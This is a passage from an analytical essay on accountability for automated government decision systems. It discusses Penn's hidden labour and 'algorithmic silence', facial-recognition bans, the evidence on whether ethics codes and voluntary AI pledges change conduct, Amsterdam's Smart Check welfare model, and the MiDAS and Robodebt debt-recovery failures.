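Courts would have to extend the existing rule a long way to reach that result. The rule suits someone who wants to do something, such as publish a pamphlet, but fears a penalty. A Medicaid recipient instead fears a mistake about eligibility, and such mistakes rarely involve conscience, the interest that Mei and Broyde most want to protect. They acknowledge that American constitutional law does not recognise a right to resist as their historical sources understood it. A community's refusal could also hurt some of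 its members, because a tenant council might reject a system that would have housed some tenants sooner.

### Penn's algorithmic silence

Penn's article in *Technology Ethics in Action* is the most sceptical of these works. Penn is interested in how much work automation creates, and for whom. All physical systems make errors and wear out, so he regards perfect automation as a fiction that depends on people whom nobody mentions. He describes five kinds of hidden labour:

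- **Ghost work** is low-paid piecework behind products that companies present as automatic. A Stanford team used 49,000 people in 167 countries to label the pictures in ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to train and test image-recognition programs.
- **Technical debt** is the repair work that programmers leave for later when they release poor code.
- **Intellectual debt** builds up when people rely on a program's answers without understanding what causes them, and leave the explaining to somebody else.
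- **Critique** is the work of finding and reporting what is wrong with these systems. The public pays for much of it. Industry produced only about a fifth of the seventy sets of recommendations on trustworthy AI that appeared between 2017 and 2019, while governments and civil society produced about half.
- **Participatory labour** is the unpaid work of users, from scanning their own shopping to repairing their reputation after a system gets something wrong.

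Most of Penn's examples involve private companies, but there are plenty in public benefits too. Colorado's caseworkers were dealing with technical debt when they followed thousands of pages of workarounds for their own system. The family that received 71 conflicting notices had to read them. In Arkansas, according to Calo and Citron, the legal aid lawyer Kevin De Liban worked out what the algorithm was doing by comparing its code and handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had come to him for help. An agency's estimate of its savings would not include any of this time.

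Penn compares these burdens to carbon emissions because each is small and easy to ignore while the total keeps growing. He worries that people could eventually spend so much time dealing with automated systems that they have none left to imagine other ways of organising society.

This is why Penn distrusts reform. A critic who finds a system's faults and helps to fix them works for its owner for free and makes the system more acceptable. The critic also supports the idea that a good version will arrive eventually, so everyone should put up with the bad one for now. Penn finds this idea in Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to Congress, when the head of Facebook repeatedly said that artificial intelligence would solve the company's problems with harmful content. Reform also makes systems more complicated, so citizens have to rely on unelected experts, and critics of technocracy can become technocrats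 themselves.

The charge applies to most of the remedies described so far. Citron's audit trails, the cryptographic proofs of Kroll and colleagues and Green's experiments all need specialists, and claimants would have to take the specialists' word for the results. But when a system already decides people's benefits, the alternative to fixing it is often to leave it broken. De Liban's investigation helped to stop the Arkansas algorithm, which suggests that criticising a system doesn't always strengthen it.

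Penn calls his own proposal "algorithmic silence", after the rests that form part of a musical composition. It means deliberately keeping "highly abstract digital decision systems" out of places where people make decisions. He argues that people do not need to understand a technology to take part in a decision that excludes it. Anyone who wants to bring the technology in, he says, has to prove beforehand that it will work without unpaid helpers to clean up after it, so the burden of experimenting falls on the people who want the experiment. Penn counts European limits on working time and the "right to disconnect" from work messages as examples of the same restraint.

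He also cites a medical study in which burnout among doctors fell from 53% to 13% after the computer was taken out of the examination room. The doctors got human assistants at the same time, so the improvement may have come mostly from the extra staff.

The biggest gap in Penn's argument is that he counts the labour that automation creates but not the labour it replaces. Filling in paper forms, queuing at a welfare office and chasing a caseworker are also unpaid work. A fair comparison would count both kinds of labour, and a simple, well-tested eligibility check might take fewer hours with software. It is also unclear whether a program that applies fixed rules is "highly abstract" enough to exclude. Penn says silence could be abused. An agency might, for instance, refuse to computerise its records so that nobody could measure how it treats people.

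### Facial recognition bans

The bans on facial recognition in American cities are Penn's main example of algorithmic silence. San Francisco stopped its own agencies from using the technology in 2019, and other cities followed. Supporters of a ban usually argue that the technology makes mistakes, as in Detroit, and that even without mistakes it would give the police too much power to track people. Better software would answer the first argument but strengthen the second, which is why some critics want a ban and not just higher standards of accuracy.

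The bans have had mixed results. New Orleans adopted one in 2020, then in 2022 allowed its police to use facial recognition again to investigate violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces, which the bans did not cover, to run searches for them.

A national law would close that gap. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, reports that members of Congress reintroduced a bill in September 2026 to stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems. The bill would also withhold some federal grants from states that do not pass similar bans. Wrongful arrests that followed false matches are still reaching the courts, including in lawsuits the American Civil Liberties Union filed in Maryland and Florida in 2026.

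Cities have recently been debating a related technology, cameras that automatically read car number plates. In November 2026, San Diego's council voted unanimously to stop using cameras made by the company Flock, five months after a majority had voted to keep the contract (PANA, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock*, 2026). In *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, Hindmon and Rusch (2026) attribute the decision to members who changed their minds amid growing concern about privacy and abuse by the police. In December, Providence's council voted to ban police use of the cameras, but the mayor promised a veto (The Providence Focal, *Providence City Council Bans Flock License Plate Readers*, 2026).

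San Diego refused the cameras after using them, so this was not proof before use. It does show that an elected body can withdraw a system it has approved, which is useful when the harm becomes clear only later. It also shows that such decisions are unstable, because a shift of a few votes can reverse them.

### What refusal costs

Human decisions also have serious faults. Officials in Arkansas said computers would not play favourites as nurses might, and favouritism was a reasonable concern. Green accepts that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than officials do, which is one reason he thinks it unwise to reject them all. Calo and Citron accept that when money is short, a more efficient agency can help more people. The people who lose out when an agency refuses a good system are hard to see, because they go on waiting or receive the same wrong decisions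 as before.

Whether it is worth waiting for proof depends partly on how often new systems turn out to be bad. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a year, and its caseworkers wrongly refuse 800 of them. Good software would wrongly refuse 500, and bad software 2,000. If the agency spends a year testing software that turns out to be good, it wrongly refuses 300 more people than if it had used the software immediately. If it skips the tests and runs bad software for a year, it wrongly refuses 1,200 more people than its caseworkers would have. With these invented figures, and tests that reliably detect bad software, a year of testing prevents more wrong refusals on average than it causes if the chance of bad software is above one in five.

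Nobody knows the real chance of failure, because the failures that reach court are not a fair sample. The calculation also leaves out Penn's hidden labour, the cost of the tests and the possibility that an agency would notice bad software sooner. But it explains why reasonable people disagree about the burden of proof. Someone who has spent years suing over systems like the one in Arkansas will put the chance of failure much higher than someone who has watched caseworkers struggle with a backlog.

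An agency could also reduce the drawbacks of waiting by running the software alongside its caseworkers without acting on the results, then examining the cases where the two disagreed. Or it could run a limited trial, as Amsterdam did before abandoning a welfare fraud model. Neither method would satisfy people who object to a use in principle, because their objection does not depend on test results.

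Calo and Citron reply that automation has replaced the possibility of human bias with the certainty of systemic bias. This is too strong as a general claim, because a well-designed program may be less biased than the officials it replaces. But they are right that the scale is different, since one prejudiced caseworker cannot mistreat everybody in the state. Green adds that an agency can refuse an algorithm and still make other reforms. It could write clearer rules, supervise its staff better or hire more of them. Those reforms also cost money, though, and many agencies automated because they were short of money.

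The remaining objection is that a ban needs enforcement as much as a principle does. Supporters of bans can fairly answer that it is easier to tell whether an agency uses a system than whether the system is fair. That answer is strong for cameras on poles, which anyone can see, but weak for face searches, because the police can run one in private, or ask another force to, and then describe the result as a tip. A ban on such searches would need a record of every search, including those officers request from other forces, and a rule that prosecutors must tell defendants about them. If a court could then throw out evidence from a forbidden search, the police would have a reason to obey the ban.

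## Do stated principles change what developers do?

Researchers have studied whether unenforced principles affect individual programmers, companies that made public pledges, and public bodies. The fullest record comes from Amsterdam, which followed most of the usual ethical advice when it built a welfare algorithm and then abandoned the algorithm.

### Programmers and the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018 as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code influences developers' decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's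 culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, each ending in a choice between two actions, with "unsure" as a third answer. In one, a developer could copy data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Students and professionals who saw the code did not answer any of the 11 significantly differently from those who didn't. In another vignette, which resembled the Volkswagen scandal, the developer could write software to evade a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write the software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

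The groups were too small to reveal a modest effect. In a vignette about collecting users' data, 28% of the students who saw the code chose one option, compared with 44% of the other students, and even that gap could easily be due to chance. The choices were also hypothetical. Because the control group had read that the company had strong ethical standards, the experiment measured only what the code adds to such a general statement.

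When the researchers asked afterwards about news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from well-known disasters than from a code. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with, and only one professional mentioned the scandal.

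In a later trial, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025, *Codes of ethics in IT*) gave a multimedia version of the ACM code to some of 225 IT students and professionals and also found no measurable difference in how they answered ethical dilemmas. They describe this kind of exposure as passive and recommend testing more active kinds. The two experiments make it unlikely that just showing programmers a code has a large effect, but they do not test the years of training and discussion that Floridi and colleagues have in mind when they defend principles.

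### An experiment with working code

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured what engineers built rather than what they said they would do. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university training course, each wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the biographical details in a job application. The researchers ran the programs on 20,000 people whose real test scores they had, to see whom each program underrated.

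The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups. One received training data with realistic gaps (some kinds of people were underrepresented), and another received data without the gaps. A third group received the data with gaps and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a plain-language guide to correcting for the gaps.

Better data reduced bias the most, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder, the closest of these measures to an ethical principle, made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic. The systematic errors largely remained. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder.

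The experiment was a graded exercise in predicting test scores, which is quite different from working under a government contract on a system that decides who gets food stamps. But it suggests why good intentions may not be enough. An engineer who wants to be fair still has to know what is wrong with the data and how to correct it.

The prospect of regulation seems to get managers' attention, at least. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) showed more than a thousand American managers different proposed AI regulations, assigned at random. Reading about regulation led managers to give more importance to ethical issues in AI. This was another survey, so it measured the managers' attitudes and not what they did afterwards.

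### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, with no penalty for breaking them. Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model.

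Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's summary but 23% in its detailed results, because the summary lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among 11 companies that scored zero, while the detailed results give it full marks.

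A zero means the researchers found no adequate published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how. The scores can also be too generous. Companies passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated images and sound even if they had no model that produced either, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

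The scores also cannot show that the pledge caused the conduct. The researchers would have needed to know what the companies did before they signed, or to compare them with similar companies that never signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies published what their models can do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

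None of the contractors in the Tennessee, Colorado or Michigan cases signed these commitments, so the scores are indirect evidence about benefits software. But they show how little outsiders can learn about whether a company has kept a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within months on what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

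A more specific pledge would be easier to check. In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

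In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roadmap of safety goals, published risk reports and external review. Anthropic said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close outside observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

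Anthropic has since acted more cautiously than its critics might have predicted. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, by its own assessment, it met a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early. On 30 November it delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Amodei announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for AI legislation.

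Anthropic held back a model nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. The withdrawn promise can hardly have been the reason, so the delay does little to show that stated principles change what developers do. The company's leaders may care about safety whatever the policy says, or they may have been responding to public pressure. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right when the company writes the policy, can change it and judges its own compliance.

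Voluntary policies may have had a clearer effect on legislation. GovAI describes such policies as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. This supports the argument that principles help bring about laws, although any resulting change in conduct would be partly due to enforcement.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the initial screening. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

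The city took great care. Its data scientists chose an interpretable model and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The entry for *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights, along with training for staff against automation bias. If the model flagged an application, one official would check whether it merited investigation, a second would investigate and a third would decide whether to refuse it.

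The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The council's comments led the team to use fewer factors and drop age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and argued that scoring every applicant was therefore disproportionate, but the city continued the project.

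### The bias tests

Before testing the model for fairness, the city had to decide how to measure it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model by several measures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
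| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. If two groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

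By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers tended to show the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse among cases that had not merited investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western background and a suspicious application. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate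 than caseworkers. But the correction made the model worse for full-time parents by one measure, and men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He also thought it wrong in principle to judge applicants by other people's past behaviour.

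### The pilot and the decision to stop

For about three months in 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and people it flagged could now face investigation. The model flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, and it was barely better at identifying the applications that merited investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

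Part of the failure arose because more than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore greatly overestimated the number of problems, and the team could have compensated by raising the score needed for a flag. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because each group had so few applications.

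The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

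The city then went back to its caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. The public register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the statement that the model selects cases better than staff do.

### Principles or tests?

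The city's principles did not stop Smart Check by themselves. Officials were already committed to fairness in March 2022, when the Participation Council asked them to end the project on grounds of fundamental rights, but they continued. The people who objected to the idea itself won only changes to its design. By November 2023 officials had figures from a live trial that contradicted what they had said the model would do, and the city ended the project because of those results.

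However, Amsterdam would probably not have taken those measurements without its principle of fairness. Rotterdam, which used a similar model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested for bias against vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model only after outsiders investigated. Amsterdam's team, by contrast, knew that the project would be cancelled if they could not correct the bias.

The results also went to Groot Wassink, who had the authority to end the pilot and expected to answer for it in the council chamber. That is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, although city council members had learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and nobody had asked them to vote on it. He may also have been more cautious because a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

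### How typical Amsterdam is

Most public bodies seem to do less with their principles. In *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 studies of how public organisations had tried to put ethical principles for AI into practice. The studies covered 75 measures, such as audits, staff training and ethics boards. The reviewers asked why the same measure worked in one place and failed in another. They recorded intended gains in accountability 14 times and unintended failures of accountability 28 times.

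Audits and impact assessments improved transparency when a regulator enforced them and the organisation had staff assigned to follow up. Elsewhere they often became a formality. Canada's rules on automated decisions, for example, made systems more transparent, but weak enforcement and limited support inside agencies led to biased testing. Training sometimes made staff rely on the software more. Ethics boards gave people a place to discuss problems, but many could not enforce their conclusions. One success was a programme in which experts checked an employment service's system every quarter and made it fairer.

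Gagua and colleagues also found that technical staff often made the important choices about fairness, because nobody else understood the system well enough to question them. People from outside were often consulted and then ignored. The Participation Council had a little more influence, since it changed the model's design, but it could not stop the project.

These totals count only the outcomes that researchers reported, so they are not a failure rate for public bodies. Nine of the 21 studies come from Scandinavia, and the reviewers often had to infer why a measure had worked. But the pattern fits Amsterdam fairly well. The city had its own data scientists, a test with real consequences for the project and an official prepared to act on the result, a combination that few organisations in the review had.

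### When principles have had an effect

Smart Check is the best evidence that a principle can change what developers do without a court or regulator forcing them. The principle worked there because the city turned "fairness" into a measurement before committing to the system, and because the official who received the results had more to fear from continuing than from stopping. Stopping was also fairly cheap, since the city lost about half a million euros and still had caseworkers who could take over the screening.

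Developers are less likely to keep to a principle when they have more to lose by it. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when it judged that rivals would not do the same. An agency that has already dismissed its caseworkers, or a contractor that gets paid only on launch, would face similar pressure. The experiments with programmers had the opposite problem. Participants had nothing at stake, because nobody checked their answers against the code of ethics or asked them to defend a choice.

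Amsterdam's tests were procedures, even though the city imposed them on itself. No welfare applicant could have required the city to run them or publish the results, and an applicant in Rotterdam had no way to get the same tests run.

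## What happened when automated systems lacked working procedures

Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applicants for about three months and then stopped. Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands ran their systems for years. Together they wrongly accused several hundred thousand people of owing money or committing fraud, and most of those people had some right of appeal.

These cases are not a representative sample, because systems that work, or whose errors testers catch early, attract little study. They show how particular failures developed, who noticed them and what it took to stop them, but not how often automated systems fail or whether caseworkers did better before automation.

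### How MiDAS decided that people had committed fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that the system cost $47 million and that the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Until August 2015, MiDAS could find someone guilty of fraud without any human involvement.

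The process appears in detail in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an early ruling in the claimants' suit against agency staff and vendors. The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so it took the claimants' allegations as true. On their account, the system worked as follows:

1. It compared claimants' records with those of employers and other government bodies, going back as far as six years.
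2. When it found a discrepancy, it posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account. The form asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the answers on offer was "I needed the money".
3. If the person gave certain answers, or did not reply within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud.
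4. It then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and the person had 30 days to appeal.
5. If the debt remained unpaid, the agency could take money from the person's wages and tax refunds.

Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits years earlier and had no reason to check their accounts. The claimants said the agency did not email, write or phone to tell them a questionnaire was waiting. Later evidence seems to weaken some of their other allegations. According to FindLaw's text of the 2023 appeal ruling, for example, the questionnaire invited people to add a statement and evidence. But it did not explain what the agency suspected, so they would have had to guess what evidence to send.

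One source of discrepancies was a formula that spread a person's earnings evenly over three months. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight weeks. The system divides $5,200 by 13 and concludes that she earned $400 every week, so she seems to have hidden $400 in each of the eight weeks when she had no work. If she received $300 a week in benefits, the state could demand the $2,400 back and add a penalty of $9,600. Her final payslip would probably clear her. (The figures are invented, but the formula and the penalty are the ones the court described.)

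### What the 93% figure measures

The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from a 2016 review of cases that the computer had decided alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 fraud cases and overturned 20,965.

The Sixth Circuit attributed this review to Michigan's Auditor General, but FOX 17 (2016) reported at the time that the agency had done it itself. The Auditor General had published a different figure. According to WDET's *Levin* (2016), the Auditor General found that the computer was wrong in more than 90% of appealed cases. People who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't, so that figure may not apply to everyone else.

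In 2017 the agency finished reviewing the fraud cases that nobody had appealed. The results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 review, decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Completed review, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
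| Completed review, started by computer and referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Completed review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gave the overall reversal rate, about 44,000 cases, in its headline. The agency did not say whether the 40,195 computer-only cases included the 22,427 it had examined the year before. If they did, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only cases. 85% is therefore a better overall figure than 93% for decisions made by the computer alone.

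Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The fourfold penalty was for fraud, but the software could not judge intent.

The agency had given a different explanation three months earlier, when it was partway through reviewing the cases that had involved staff. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals so far were cases in which it had averaged wages over a quarter. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging as proof that someone had worked. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but the agency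 had accused them without evidence that could show it.

False accusations also brought in money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund holding penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. This income gave the state less reason to look for the system's mistakes, though it does not show that anyone wanted the system to make them.

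### Appeals, lawsuits and refunds in Michigan

Some people did get hearings, and the judges saw what was wrong. Gilman quotes one judge as saying that the agency's evidence "would be laughable" if the matter were not so serious. Agency managers complained about critical judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who pressured the judges. By 2014, Gilman writes, judges had heard enough such cases to alert the agency to the problem.

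Grant Bauserman's experience, described in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), shows how little an appeal could achieve. He collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and said he owed $19,910. He appealed on time through its website, but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its decisions "null and void", and it eventually returned his money.

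Teddy Broe, another claimant in the suit, missed the deadline because the notices had gone to an online account he no longer used. He wrote to the agency in April 2015 to explain, but it took his tax refunds in May. The agency rejected his appeal as late, then reversed its decision in November.

Both men got their money back, so the question for the courts was whether the state also had to pay damages for taking it without due process. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue for damages. Quoting a law review article, it said that a right with no remedy is only "a voluntary obligation that a person can fulfill or not at his whim". This is close to the distinction between an ethical principle and an enforceable procedure. The dissenters mainly objected that only the legislature could create a claim for damages. They did not deny that courts could order the state to stop violating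 people's rights.

The state agreed to a $20 million settlement three months later. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records the court's final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. About 3,000 people shared the money (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024), an average of nearly $7,000 each before any deductions. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those whose money the agency had taken without giving them a chance to respond. Losing a job offer because of a fraud finding would not have qualified someone who never paid the penalty.

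Separately, the agency's own reviews led to refunds of about $20.8 million. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Gilman describes evictions, ruined credit and suicide attempts among those accused. Her article is inconsistent on the number of bankruptcies, giving more than a thousand in one place and over 11,000 in another.

Hardly anyone responsible for the system faced consequences. In January 2017 the state moved the head of the agency to "special projects". The suit against the vendors ended in 2024, when one contractor settled for $120,000 and another for $60,000.

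The agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015, and the legislature later put that change into law. In 2023 the agency hired Deloitte, the contractor behind the Tennessee Medicaid system, to replace MiDAS (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). The replacement, MiUI, started on 9 November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the state wants to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims. That division is sensible if the software can identify complicated claims, which MiDAS failed to do when it treated a woman who had lost her job in the middle of a quarter as a simple case of fraud.

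### Michigan's second due process case

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's due process problems continued after it stopped making automated fraud findings. In 2022 another group of claimants sued in *Saunders v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. According to the agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024), it had ordered people to repay benefits before dealing with their protests and appeals. The agency had done much the same to Bauserman in 2015, when it took his tax refund while his appeal was unresolved.

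The state agreed to create a $55 million fund, and the court approved the settlement in 2025. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025), the case prompted plainer instructions, online coaching for claimants and improvements to the agency's technology. The judge had ordered the agency to pause collections, and he lifted the order once the settlement was final. The pause may have been worth more to some people than the eventual payment, because it protected their wages and tax refunds during the litigation.

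*Saunders* was about when the agency collected money, and the claimants did not have to prove that a computer had made the original decisions. Gilman describes another suit that is more directly about MiDAS. In a 2017 settlement, the agency promised that a person would review every allegation of fraud. Claimants now say that it has broken that agreement and is still improperly freezing benefits and demanding repayment. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of the claimants and claims but allowed others to continue. Michigan also changed its rules on appeals and relief from repayment in July 2026, according to The Alpena News' *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026).

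### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake with averages on a much larger scale. Centrelink, which pays the country's social security benefits, bases many payments on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had annual figures. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and soon became known as Robodebt, the government divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while unemployed.

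Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years, but staff used to make further inquiries, often with employers, before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the average themselves, in some cases by finding payslips several years old. If they did not, they got a bill. The first letters did not include the telephone number of the helpline set up to deal with them.

Lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averages in this way. The proposal still reached the cabinet with an assurance that the law did not need to change. In early 2017, after many complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and recommended clearer letters and better support. The ombudsman did not declare the scheme unlawful, partly because officials had not been open about the legal advice.

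People could also appeal to an independent body, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on social security tribunals for decades, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. He reached the same conclusion in several more cases that year, as did other members. Centrelink followed these rulings in the individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and Centrelink did not appeal to the next level, where a ruling would have been public. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it expired later in 2017.

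Two women then took the dispute to the Federal Court, with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government cancelled the first woman's debt before the court could rule. In the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was invalid, a few days after announcing that it would stop claiming debts based on averages alone. By then more than two and a half years had passed since Carney's first ruling, and nearly five since the lawyers' warning.

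A class action produced the main settlement. When the Federal Court approved it in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, who had paid about A$751 million of it. The government cancelled the debts and refunded the payments. The settlement also included A$112 million, roughly as compensation for the government's use of people's money, but nothing for distress. Some of the A$112 million went on legal costs.

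A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later revealed more about what officials had known. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led it, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who killed themselves while Centrelink was pursuing them for debts. The claimants' lawyers used the new evidence to challenge the earlier settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

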